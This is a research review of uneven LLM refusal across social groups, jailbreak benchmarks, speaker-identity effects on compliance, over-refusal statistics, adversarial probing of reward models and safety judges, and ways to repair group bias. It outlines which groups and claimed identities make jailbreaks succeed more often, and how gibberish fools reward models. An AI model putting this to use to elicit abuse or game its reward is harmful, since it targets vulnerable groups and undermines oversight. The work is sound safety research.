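Chatbots refuse to write abuse about some groups more often than about others. In at least one study, they also complied with harmful requests more often when the user claimed certain identities. An attacker could exploit either difference, whatever its cause. But the two results come from different kinds of test, and they seem to point in opposite directions.

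### Protection by target group

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, measured how well models withstand jailbreaks that ask for hateful content about a particular group. Their test set, MiJaBench, has 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese covering 16 minority groups. They ran every prompt on 14 models: four sizes each of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, plus GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They calculated each model's defence rate, the share of prompts that failed to obtain the harmful content. The table shows the English results for six of the models.

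| Model | Overall defence rate | Best-protected group | Worst-protected group | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | Black people, 54% | People with mental disabilities, 12% | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | Black people, 75% | People with physical disabilities, 38% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | Black people, 67% | Chinese people, 33% | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | Black people, 42% | People with physical disabilities, 10% | 32 |
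| Qwen 3 32B | 16% | Black people, 31% | People with mental disabilities, 7% | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | LGBTQIA+ people, 49% | Chinese people, 27% | 22 |

Across all 14 models, the average defence rate was 25%. The rate was 12 points above average for Black people and 7 points above for LGBTQIA+ people, but 8 points below for people with mental or physical disabilities and 6 points below for Chinese people. It was slightly above average for Mexican people, although they and Chinese people are both frequent targets of xenophobic abuse. Brito and colleagues infer that models learn to defend particular groups, mostly those prominent in American public debate, and do not learn to recognise abuse in general.

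The order of the groups was similar in Portuguese, but the gaps were smaller. Protection was 5 points above average for Black people and 4 points below average for disabled people. Elderly people, whom the English prompts did not cover, had the weakest protection, at 7 points below average.

Three language models judged whether each response was harmful, by majority vote. A response that supplied the requested content counted as harmful even if it included a disclaimer. Human experts labelled 2,112 responses as a check, and the majority vote matched their labels 90.5% of the time. The judges may also have group biases, but the most likely kind would hide the gap. A judge that missed some abuse of disabled people would count it as a successful defence, making disabled people look better protected than they are.

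The prompts are a bigger problem because they differ in more than the group they target. Each started from a piece of hate speech about its target group, drawn from varied sources. If the material about disabled people was milder or more ambiguous than the material about Black people, models might comply with it more often even if they treated the two groups alike. The researchers calculated margins of error of at most 2.5 points, but these cover only chance variation between prompts.

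*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by inserting each of 41 groups into the same 800 harmful requests. It tests GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Attribute | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men and women |
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian, French |
| Religion | Jewish, followed by Muslim | Taoist |
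| Sexual orientation | Varies by model | Heterosexual |

The differences were statistically significant for every model and attribute except gender in GPT-4o (p = 0.087). When a request was about someone with both an often-refused identity and a rarely refused one, models generally refused it about as often as a request about the often-refused group alone. In follow-up tests on Llama 3.1, a high refusal rate for a group did not reliably stop users from obtaining abuse about that group.

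The study's automatic classifier identified full refusals well but often confused full compliance with partial refusal, in which the model supplies the content along with a disclaimer. Both contain the abuse, so the rate of full refusal is the better measure of protection. The study did not grade how severe the abuse was and ran each test only once.

The two studies' results for Chinese people seem to conflict. GPT-4o had one of its higher refusal rates for them, while GPT-4o mini's defence rate for them was 8 points below its average. The studies tested different models, but they also used different comparison groups. The swap test compared Chinese people with other nationalities, including Americans and French people, whereas MiJaBench compared them only with other minority groups.

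### Gaps without a jailbreak

Gaps between groups are much smaller, in percentage points, when the prompt contains no jailbreak. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* tested 21 open models on hate speech from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about different groups. Most models produced unsafe content for less than 0.25% of the hateful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 0.20% of those about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims. The same model produced harmful content for 57% of MiJaBench's English prompts.

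The rate of 0.20% is five times 0.04%, but the choice of judge made a larger difference. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe responses to hateful prompts was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under another. The audit's clearest case of weak protection was Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter Indian model, which produced unsafe content for 9% of prompts about mental disability. MiJaBench also found weak protection for this group. For most of the models, though, the target group seems to matter in practice only after a jailbreak has weakened the refusal.

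The audit also shows that refusing more harmless prompts about a group does not guarantee fewer unsafe responses about it. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, its highest rate for any group, but its rate of unsafe responses about them (0.19%) was almost as high as its rate for women. Across the 21 models, needless refusals and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

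### Whether larger models widen the gap

Brito and colleagues claim that larger models protect groups less evenly. In their main example, Qwen 3, the overall defence rate rose from 2% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version to 16% in the 32-billion-parameter version, and the standard deviation across groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. But when a model withstands only 2% of attacks overall, its defence rates for different groups can't differ much, so the spread was likely to widen as the overall rate rose.

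Llama 3 provides a better test because its smallest model already had a defence rate of 36%. The gap in defence rate between the best- and worst-protected groups grew with model size, from 22 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 25 at 3 billion, 29 at 8 billion and 34 at 70 billion. Odds, which are a fairer measure when overall rates differ, show the same trend. The odds of a successful defence were 2.6 times as high for the best-protected group as for the worst in the smallest model, and 4.1 times as high in the largest.

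The widening is therefore probably real in this family, though the four models differ in version and training as well as size. The 70-billion-parameter model protected every group at least as well as the 1-billion-parameter model did, but it improved most for groups that were already well protected. The widening therefore doesn't mean that larger models were more dangerous for the neglected groups.

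### Protection by speaker group

The best-known figures on how compliance varies with the speaker's group are now old. They come from *BiasJailbreak* (Lee and Seong, 2024), which sent models the same harmful requests with the writer claiming a marginalised identity, a privileged identity or none. The table shows how often four of the models complied.

| Model | No stated identity | Marginalised identity | Privileged identity |
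|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 54.7% | 41.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.0% | 33.7% | 27.6% |
| Llama 2 | 24.0% | 28.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 3.0% |

All nine models in Lee and Seong's main comparison complied more often when the writer claimed a marginalised identity. The consistent direction suggests a real effect, but the study used a single prompt format, so the effect might disappear with different wording. Each model also generated the identities it was tested on, so the averages for different models cover different groups. When Lee and Seong tested Llama 2 on a second set of harmful requests, the compliance gap shrank from 8.8 points to 2.8.

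The test of success was also loose because, like the one Xie and colleagues used, it counted any response without a standard refusal phrase. The prompt format made harmless responses without such phrases likely, so the real rates of harmful compliance were probably lower than those in the table. The gap between groups could also partly reflect differences in how often models used stock phrases when declining different people.

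Adding identities to an already strong attack made little difference. The attack's success rate rose from 98% to 100% on Llama 2 and from 95% to 99% on Phi-mini, a small Microsoft model. Because the initial rates were so high, there was little room for improvement, and an attacker with access to that method would hardly need the identities.

Later studies of personas found less consistent effects. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability on 16 models, using three tasks and nine paraphrases of each prompt. They counted false refusals, not harmful answers. Some personas increased false refusals in some models, but the effect was smaller in more capable models, and the researchers conclude that earlier work had overestimated it. Varying the tasks and wording let them check whether the effect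 depended on either, which Lee and Seong could not do with a single format.

*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) used regression to separate the effects of the persona, the target group and the prompt template on refusals in four models. Most personas made Qwen and Ernie refuse less often than they did with no persona. In DeepSeek, some personas increased refusals and others had little effect or reduced them. These personas were roles for the model to play, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models respond to a user's identity, but they suggest that an identity effect found in one model may not carry over to another.

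### Why the results seem to conflict

The swap test by target group found that models protect several marginalised groups more than majorities, while Lee and Seong found that models refuse less when a marginalised person appears to be asking. These findings are compatible because the first is about whom a request targets and the second is about who seems to be making it. They appear to conflict only if both are read as measuring "bias against marginalised groups". Lee and Seong add to the confusion by describing the attacks at one point as directed at marginalised groups, although the identity in their prompts was the writer's.

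Both results can be true. A model that has learned to be especially considerate toward certain groups may be less willing to insult them or refuse their requests. None of these studies tested this explanation. A test would need to vary both the requester's group and the target's group in the same harmful requests, for example by having members of two religions each ask for abuse about both groups.

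The studies also cover different groups. MiJaBench compares minorities only with one another and found disabled people among the worst protected, so models do not give every marginalised group strong protection. The identities in Lee and Seong's study came from the models and differed in wealth as well as gender. The study's averages could hide groups for which the effect is absent or reversed.

### What a user would gain

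An attacker can claim any identity or none, so the fair comparison is between claiming a marginalised identity and claiming none. In Lee and Seong's figures, claiming a marginalised identity raises GPT-4o's compliance from 46.0% to 54.7% and Llama 3's from 5.0% to 6.5%. If attempts were independent, this would save an attacker only a few attempts, reducing the average number needed from 2.2 to 1.8 with GPT-4o and from 20 to about 15 with Llama 3.

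The gap between target groups is larger, but someone who wants abuse about Black people gains nothing from knowing that a model complies more readily with requests about disabled people. The gap mainly affects which groups are harmed. Based on MiJaBench's figures, 1,000 jailbreak prompts targeting each group would get GPT-4o mini to produce about 880 pieces of hateful content about people with mental disabilities and 460 about Black people. That difference is substantial for a harassment campaign that needs a lot of material.

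The jailbreak technique affects defence rates more than the target group does. Brito and colleagues used four techniques, and the average defence rate in English ranged from 39% against the least effective to 7% against the most effective. That 32-point gap is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-protected groups, which was about 20 points when averaged over the same models.

### Whether the reward model is the cause

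A reward model could produce either gap if its refusal margin were smaller for some groups, but several other parts of a chatbot could also produce them.

Pretraining and the refusal examples used in supervised training are both possible sources of uneven refusals. A model pretrained on many condemnations of racism but few of contempt for disabled people might start out more willing to express that contempt than to write racist text. Because the same weakness appears in models from several developers, *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* suggests that safety data concentrate on prominent groups and neglect disability, though it acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot confirm this. Even if the suggestion is right, the imbalance could be in the supervised examples, the preference pairs or both.

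Developers could also use system prompts, the standing instructions they place before a conversation, to request special care with certain groups. Lee and Seong list system prompts, pretraining data and safety training as possible sources of bias, and say it is difficult to tell which is responsible. Brito and colleagues used each developer's default system prompt, so those prompts may have affected their results.

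Separate safety filters are a less likely explanation for the uneven refusals. Twelve of the models in MiJaBench have open weights and can run without a commercial service's filters, yet many had large gaps. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, setting Gemini's adjustable filter to block content with a high probability of harm, rather than leaving it off, did not significantly change its responses. Google may have other safeguards that users cannot switch off.

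*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* argues that training after pretraining matters more than architecture or size, because refusal rates are stable within model families. But its own figures vary within the Llama family. On ToxiGen, Llama 3 8B refused 17.1% of harmless prompts and Llama 3.3 70B refused 2.0%. Two other models in the audit, Qwen 2.5 32B and DeepSeek-R1 32B, provide better evidence for the claim. DeepSeek made its model by fine-tuning a Qwen 2.5 base model on example answers, without training it against a reward model. On harmful prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark, 15.7% of the DeepSeek model's responses were unsafe, compared with none of the Qwen model's. Since the two share their pretraining, later training must account for most of the difference. But this comparison doesn't isolate the reward model's contribution, and it measures overall compliance, not gaps between groups.

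The size of a gap cannot identify its cause either. GPT-4o mini complied with 88% of MiJaBench's English prompts about people with mental disabilities and 46% of those about Black people. Under the two-answer formula, and if the starting model had been equally willing to comply with both, the difference in refusal margin needed to produce this gap is

ln(0.88 / 0.12) − ln(0.46 / 0.54) ≈ 2.15, multiplied by β

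With a drift penalty of β = 1, the margin would have to be 2.15 points smaller for people with mental disabilities, far more than the average shifts of 0.18 for race and 0.29 for gender that Demir and colleagues measured with a different reward model. With β = 0.1, a difference of about 0.2 points would be enough. Outsiders don't know which β OpenAI used, so a biased reward model remains possible but unproven.

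To settle the question, researchers would need to measure a reward model's refusal margins by group and then the refusals of a policy trained with it. A limited literature search found no study that does both. Demir and colleagues come closest, but they used ordinary requests and did not report refusals. The studies of refusals by group did not score responses with the chatbots' reward models.

Researchers could test whether the reward model causes uneven refusals by using an open model whose developer also released its reward model and a copy of the policy from each stage of training. If the reward model is responsible, the gap in refusal rates between groups should appear or widen during training against it, and should narrow when researchers repeat that stage with the refusal margins equalised across groups. If the gap was already present after supervised training and did not change afterwards,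 the earlier data would be the more likely cause.

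## Adversarial probing of reward models

Adversarial probing is a deliberate search for inputs that a reward model misjudges. Auditors can test directly for a bias they already suspect, but they need adversarial probing to find errors that nobody suspects. The table lists three kinds of search, starting with the one that relies on the most prior assumptions.

| Search | What the tester supplies | What comes out | Main cost | Typical false finding |
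|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing biases in words | Topics, reward scores and a language model that judges which answers are worse | Descriptions of features that the reward model wrongly favours | Calls to the judge | A feature that only accompanies the real cause |
| Steering answers towards wrong scores | Preference pairs, one policy that writes good answers and one that writes bad ones | Individual answers with scores that are too high or too low | Preparing and steering two policies | An answer that became garbled along the way |
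| Searching outside natural language | Prompts and access to the scores | Nonsense with very high scores | Many thousands of scored responses | An error that no ordinary text would trigger |

### Proposing biases in plain words

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to suggest possible biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. For each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or help with common unethical behaviour, they generated prompts, collected answers from six open models and scored them with the reward model. A language model then read the answers with their scores and suggested features that the high-scoring ones shared.

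To test a suggestion, another language model rewrote answers as lightly as possible to add the feature. The researchers calculated

reward bias = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

judge win rate = how often a separate judge prefers the answer with the feature

A feature counted as a bias if the reward bias was above zero and the judge win rate was below 50%. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stood in for human opinion. After each round, the search kept the most promising suggestions and used a language model to generate variations on them.

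Repeated rounds can correct a wrong guess. One early suggestion was that the reward model gave higher scores to text with typing errors, but adding them lowered the score by 0.40. Later variations led to extra spaces between words, which raised it. The final version, with three spaces between words, raised the score by 0.41 in that round, although the judge preferred it only 3% of the time.

A search that tries hundreds of suggestions will find some that look good by luck. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the suggestions that passed their search on new prompts, with rewriting models from three companies and a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. They removed duplicates and harmless features by hand, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven had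 passed every earlier check, so reporting a shortlist without a final test on unseen prompts will probably overstate the results.

The most serious confirmed problem was that the reward model favoured made-up details. On questions about events that never happened, the search suggested that it favoured quotations attributed to named officials. The researchers suspected a broader bias, so they tested invented details in general and found that they raised the score by 2.52 on average. That difference predicts that responses with invented details would be preferred 93% of the time, but the judge preferred them only 16% of the time.

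One of the 17 candidates describes answers that respond to requests about unethical behaviour by listing the mistakes that get people caught. In the published examples, the rewriting model added such a list to a refusal. If a reward model favours these answers, training could produce refusals that give the user part of what they asked for.

None of the topics or candidates concerned a social group, and the method would probably miss many group biases. When the researchers planted biases to test the first step, it worked best for features present in some but not most of the sampled answers, so it would be unlikely to suggest a bias about a group that none of the answers mentioned. The method also changes the answer, whereas an attacker controls the prompt. Finally, it detects a bias only when the judge and the reward model disagree, so it would miss any bias they share.

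Other searches of this kind have also mostly reported biases of style. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used explanations of individual scores to identify six possible biases from 50 pairs scored by one reward model, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reported between 14 and 48 biases, such as overvaluing novelty, in each language model it tested as a judge. It used a looser rule, counting a bias if adding it to wrong answers raised the judge's error rate at all, so some of these may be chance results. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) started from the internal representations of more than 27,000 pairs of responses instead of a language model's guesses, and compared what drove three judges' choices with what drove people's.

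### Steering answers towards the wrong score

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that searches for a reward model's errors without anyone having to describe them first. It uses one policy that generates the kind of answer people preferred and another, trained on reversed labels, that generates the kind they rejected. The reward model's scores steer the first policy towards good answers that score low and the second towards bad answers that score high. The search succeeds if a good answer scores below the rejected answer in the original pair, or a bad one scores above the preferred answer.

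Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on 512 examples from each of two safety datasets, Anthropic's and BeaverTails. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether the new answers were still as harmful or harmless as the originals. REFORM found good answers with wrongly low scores more effectively than random edits or prompts based on a list of features. For harmful answers with wrongly high scores, which matter more to an attacker, it did only about as well as those methods. Letting the policies choose less likely words uncovered more of these errors but made the text harder to read.

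One published example shows how difficult such failures are to interpret. For a request for help attacking a financial institution, two answers that described such attacks scored 3.3 and 2.1, while a refusal scored −1.2, which is 4.5 points below the higher-scoring answer. The refusal was full of misspellings and stray capital letters, so a clean one might have scored much better. The dataset had also labelled one of the harmful answers as preferred.

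Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that REFORM finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them. They used the examples to retrain the reward model but did not sort them by social group. A tester could sort them this way and check whether any group made up a larger share of the failures than of the prompts.

### Nonsense with high scores

Adversarial searches need not be limited to text that makes sense. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find meaningless text that scores highly. They needed only the reward model's scores, not its weights. They targeted the same Skywork model that Wang and colleagues had studied. They ran two versions of the search and tested each on 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt.

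| Response | Average score | Scored above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.5 | – |
| Random text | −3.4 | 0% |
| Nonsense, first version | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Nonsense, second version | 43.8 | 100% |

The search found particular patterns that the reward model overrates. The model does not overrate all unfamiliar text, since random text scored badly. A high rank on a benchmark of ordinary answers is evidently a poor predictor of how a reward model scores text unlike any it was trained on.

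These errors matter less for group bias, because nonsense contains no claims about any group and no instructions an attacker could use. The drift penalty also makes a policy unlikely to learn it. The higher-scoring nonsense outscored GPT-5 by about 26 points, which with β = 1 multiplies its probability relative to an ordinary answer by roughly 3 × 10¹¹. But if the starting model gives each of 2,000 word fragments a one-in-a-thousand chance, the whole string has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. With β = 0.001, the value Demir and colleagues used, the multiplier would be about 10¹¹⁴⁰⁰, and the ideal policy would write nonsense. Even then, ordinary training would be unlikely to reach that policy, because it reinforces only responses that the model produces during training.

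The errors matter more when a reward model scores text that outsiders can supply. Someone who contributes to a training dataset could get worthless text past a filter that keeps only high-scoring examples. Best-of-n sampling is less vulnerable because it chooses only among the policy's own responses. It would be more dangerous if adding some nonsense to a harmful answer gave it a high score. The experiment does not show that this works, because its responses were entirely nonsense.

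### Blind spots that judges share

Some developers now reward the policy with the verdict of a safety judge, a model that estimates whether a response is harmful, instead of using a trained reward model. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial judge called Jev. Jev returns a probability, so a developer can accept its confident verdicts and send uncertain ones to a stronger judge. This saves money, but a harmful answer that Jev confidently rates as safe gets no second check.

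Jev confidently called 30 of 267 responses harmless when people had labelled them harmful. It never confidently called a harmless response harmful. The researchers then ran two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on the same responses. Of Jev's 30 errors, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16.

If Jev and Llama Guard 3 made their mistakes independently, they would both miss about 3 of the 267 responses, or 1.2%. They actually both missed 15, or 5.6%. A second judge therefore adds much less assurance than it would if the errors were independent. The judges may have learned from similar data, or the responses may be hard to classify.

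Stronger judges did not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses from late in training, and the final labels marked as harmful 10 responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the 10. But the two annotators often disagreed (Cohen's kappa of 0.21), and they did not agree that any of the 10 was harmful, so some may be borderline answers rather than clear failures by the judges.

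A blind spot can also grow during training. When the reward was based on Jev's probability, the rate of answers that Jev confidently passed but a separate judge found harmful fell in all 11 runs. In the two runs where the researchers rounded the probability to pass or fail, that rate rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. A standard benchmark would not have revealed this, because its attack success rate fell from 29% to about 16% in both runs.

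Agreement between judges is weak evidence that a model protects every group equally. If several judges fail to detect abuse of the same group, they will agree that the model is safe. Searches for disagreement have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method, Adv-RM, that looks for answers which one reward model scores highly and others do not. It would miss any answer that they all overrate.

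### Whether these searches have found group effects

None of these searches of reward models and safety judges has reported that the margin by which a refusal outscores a harmful answer differs by social group. The closest result is from Lee and colleagues, who found that the rise under pass-or-fail rewards was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts. This difference is between topics rather than social groups, and a second reference judge did not confirm it. Christian and colleagues ranked whole vocabularies and found identity terms without a preset list, but they did not compare refusals with harmful answers.

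A similar search has found group effects in language models' decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. For each task, a language model read 30 cases and listed features that might influence the decisions. The researchers then added or removed each feature in up to 2,500 cases and kept the features that changed decisions without appearing in the models' stated reasons.

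In hiring, several models favoured women, or applicants whose names suggested they were Black, by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The researchers corrected for the number of features they tested, but the 95% confidence intervals for about a third of all reported biases still included zero, so some may not be real.

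The search had no instructions to look for race or religion, but the applications contained names, pronouns and other personal details that could suggest them. Wang and colleagues' topics contained no such cues. Automated searches may therefore be able to find group bias in reward models if the tester includes information about groups in the material. They would also have to look for features of the request that shrink the refusal margin, rather than features of the answer that raise its score.

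### Aiming a probe at group bias

A direct probe starts with harmful requests, each written in versions that differ only in the group they mention. This matching matters because the share of test prompts that are harmful varies by group, and *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* warns that raw refusal rates can therefore misrepresent how well a model protects each group. The tester also needs a version that mentions no group, as a baseline to show whether one group gets less protection than usual or another gets more.

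Swapping the speaker group changes only the prompt, so the refusal and the harmful answer stay identical. Swapping the target group is harder because the harmful answer has to name the new group too. A stereotype about one nationality may make no sense when applied to another, and the answer could score lower because it is incoherent. People should check that the swapped answers are about equally plausible and harmful.

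The tester scores a refusal and a harmful answer under each version and calculates

margin shift = (refusal score − harmful score for group A) − (refusal score − harmful score for group B)

If the margins are 1.2 for group A and 2.2 for group B, the shift is −1.0. With even starting odds and β = 1, the ideal policy would comply with 23% of requests about A and 10% of those about B.

The probe should compare several refusals with several harmful answers, written in different styles, because a policy can learn whichever harmful answer scores best. It should report the smallest margins between their scores as well as the average. Existing safety datasets can supply many of the answers, so testers need not write much new harmful text.

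Two controls help to rule out false findings. Swapping words unrelated to any group, such as one town for another, shows how much the margin moves when any word changes. Repeating the probe on harmless requests, with a helpful answer in place of the harmful one, shows whether the reward model favours refusals less for one group on all requests or only on dangerous ones. Making fewer comparisons also reduces false findings. Comparing every pair among forty groups takes 780 tests, of which about 39 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, while comparing each group with the version of the request that names no group takes only 40.

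A shift that survives these checks shows how the reward model scores text, but not how a policy trained on it will behave. Wang and colleagues note that a policy may never learn a reward model's bias if the policy rarely writes the kind of text that would earn the extra reward. Conversely, in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, reward models with no preference for the keyword still selected answers that contained it.

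Best-of-n sampling is an easy next step because it needs no training. The tester samples several responses to each new version of the requests, selects the one the reward model scores highest, and counts how often the selected response is harmful for each group. The stronger test is to train a policy against the reward model and compare its attack success rate for each group before and after training. People should label at least a sample of the responses from every group, including those that all the automated judges rate as safe.

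## Correcting the bias once it is found

A developer who finds that a reward model protects one group less well than others can change the preference data, the reward model, the scores it outputs or the policy. Researchers have tried repairs at all four points, but they have not tested some of them on group bias. A repair can make scores fairer without making harmful answers harder to elicit, and one method made reward models worse at distinguishing safe answers from unsafe ones.

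### Adding preference pairs

Kumar and colleagues corrected the bias towards identity statements by changing the training data. They added three copies of every preference pair, put a randomly chosen pair of statements before the two responses in each copy, and kept the original label. Each statement then appeared about equally often before preferred and rejected responses, so the reward model could no longer use it to predict which response people preferred.

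The researchers trained reward models on the enlarged datasets, using Llama 2 7B, and reported the results in charts without exact figures. After this training, the statements affected accuracy much less, and the models showed little preference between women and men or between racial groups. Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed. Even without training on statements about gender, adding statements about race reduced the effect of gender statements, though less than adding gender statements did.

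One side effect was a marked preference for answers with no statement, whereas models trained on the original Reddit data had preferred answers with one. The researchers see this as a sign that the model ignores irrelevant information. It might equally be a new bias, which a developer would miss by only comparing one group's statement with another's.

To protect against unsafe output, a developer would have to adapt the method by varying the group in the prompt and pairing a refusal with a harmful answer. If the refusal is labelled as better whichever group the prompt mentions, the training data gives the reward model no basis for scoring the harmful answer higher for one of them. Kumar's team assumed that adding a statement never changes which answer people prefer. That is reasonable for a request for bomb-making instructions, but whether a joke about an accent is friendly or abusive may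 depend on whether the person telling it has that accent. People would need to recheck the labels in such cases after each change of group.

### Retraining the reward model for equal scores

Li and colleagues proposed a method called FaRM (Fair Reward Modeling), which retrains an existing reward model. They asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each demographic group would. In their test of these answers, non-religious perspectives scored −6.33 on average and Buddhist ones −7.23. FaRM takes pairs of answers that the original reward model scored very differently and minimises

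(1 − λ) × average of (r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here a₁ and a₂ are two groups' answers to question x, and r is the reward model's score. The first term pushes the two scores together. The second measures how far the model's parameters, θ, have moved from their original values, θ₀, and λ sets the balance between the terms. If λ were 0, the model could reach a perfect result by giving every answer the same score, and if λ were 1, its parameters would stay at θ₀.

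The table shows results for two small reward models. The agreement gap is the average over nine personal attributes, and the last four rows give accuracy on RewardBench.

| | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 3.2 3B, before | Llama 3.2 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement gap, in percentage points | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Mean squared difference in score | 0.534 | 0.078 | 2.671 | 0.447 |
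| Chat | 94.4% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 81.8% |
| Hard chat | 40.8% | 37.8% | 84.9% | 73.9% |
| Safety | 49.9% | 45.4% | 92.7% | 87.5% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% | 71.1% | 94.5% | 86.1% |

The repair raised the Llama model's error rate on the safety tests from 7.3% to 12.5%, although Li's team describes the loss of accuracy as slight. The Gemma model was no better than guessing on safety before the repair and worse than guessing afterwards. For a developer worried about unsafe output, this could easily outweigh the benefit of a smaller agreement gap.

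The fall in the squared difference is also less impressive than it looks, because multiplying every score by 0.4 would cut it by 84%, about as much as FaRM did, without changing any ranking. The same scaling would cut a refusal margin of 3 to 1.2, which in the two-answer example with β = 1 raises compliance from 4.7% to 23%. A developer whose repair compresses scores therefore has to lower β to match.

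Compression cannot explain the smaller agreement gap, because agreement depends only on rankings. But a reward model that ranked answers at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap, so some of the improvement may come from the loss of accuracy. The researchers say agreement improved for groups the model had previously matched poorly and sometimes fell slightly for those it had matched well. They also chose the best value of λ using the test data, which tends to make results look better than they are.

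FaRM does not act on the refusal margin directly, because its training pairs consist of opinions on controversial questions rather than refusals paired with harmful answers. To equalise refusal margins, it would need a different first term, such as the squared difference between two groups' margins. It would also need a condition that keeps both margins large, because the squared difference would be zero even if both margins were zero.

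### Retraining on discovered failures

Another way to repair a reward model is to correct particular mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang retrained their reward models on the failures that REFORM's search had found. In the new training data, good answers that scored too low can serve as chosen responses, and bad answers that scored too high as rejected ones. They report that the retrained models were more robust to such failures and kept their quality on ordinary pairs.

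The repair is limited by how well the search finds wrongly scored answers, and REFORM's search was no better than simpler methods at finding harmful answers that score too highly. It also sometimes produced garbled refusals, and training a reward model to score these higher would do little for a policy that rarely writes them.

A developer could use the same approach on a weak refusal margin by adding pairs about the neglected group in which a clean refusal is preferred to a harmful answer. If the refusal is preferred in every added pair, the Bradley-Terry penalty keeps falling as the margin grows, so it can't be used to tell when the margin is large enough. The reward model may learn to prefer refusing whenever the group is mentioned. To prevent this, the new pairs should also include harmless requests about the group, with a helpful answer as the chosen response.

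### Removing a bias from finished scores

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, corrected reward models without retraining them. They collected texts with an unwanted feature, such as excessive length, and matching texts without it. For each set, they averaged the reward model's internal representation just before the layer that produces the score. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that stands for the feature. They then removed that direction from the representation h of every text:

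corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how strongly the feature is present, and α sets how much of it to remove. In most of the experiments α was 1, which removes all of it.

To test the method on length, the researchers had five reward models choose between a wrong answer to a school maths problem and a correct one, which was either concise or padded with extra explanation. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. The table shows how often three of the models chose the correct answer.

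| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

The first two models had penalised padding so heavily that they often preferred a wrong answer, and the correction fixed most of this. DeBERTa, an older model, had favoured padding. Its gap fell from 34 points to 1, but only because it became as bad at recognising padded correct answers as it already was at recognising concise ones.

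Removing several biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But in Skywork-Qwen-8B, the model in which Demir and colleagues measured race and gender effects, removing them roughly halved the average gap in score between chosen and rejected responses, from 10.7 points to 5.5. As with FaRM, a developer would have to adjust β or risk weakening the training towards refusal.

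Fein's team also compared their method with an earlier length correction that fits one overall relationship between length and score. They had each reward model choose the best of 64 responses to the same prompt. The earlier method cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled responses from all prompts. But among responses to a single prompt, the correlation was 0.12, slightly higher than the 0.10 without correction. The team's method reduced it to 0.04. A correction for group bias could similarly equalise groups' average scores across a whole dataset but leave the gaps between responses to the same prompt, which are what training uses.

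Fein's method failed on sycophancy. In one set of tests, removing the direction for agreement with the user cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of accepting wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut the model's rate of accepting correct suggestions, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths problems, removing the direction made AllenAI-Llama-8B accept more wrong suggestions. The researchers conclude that agreement is entangled with useful information in the reward model.

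The paper does not test the method on any group bias. It lists fairness and sycophancy among the biases expected to resist the method, and warns that correcting one feature can redirect a bias to related features. For instance, removing a direction for stated gender might leave the reward model relying on names.

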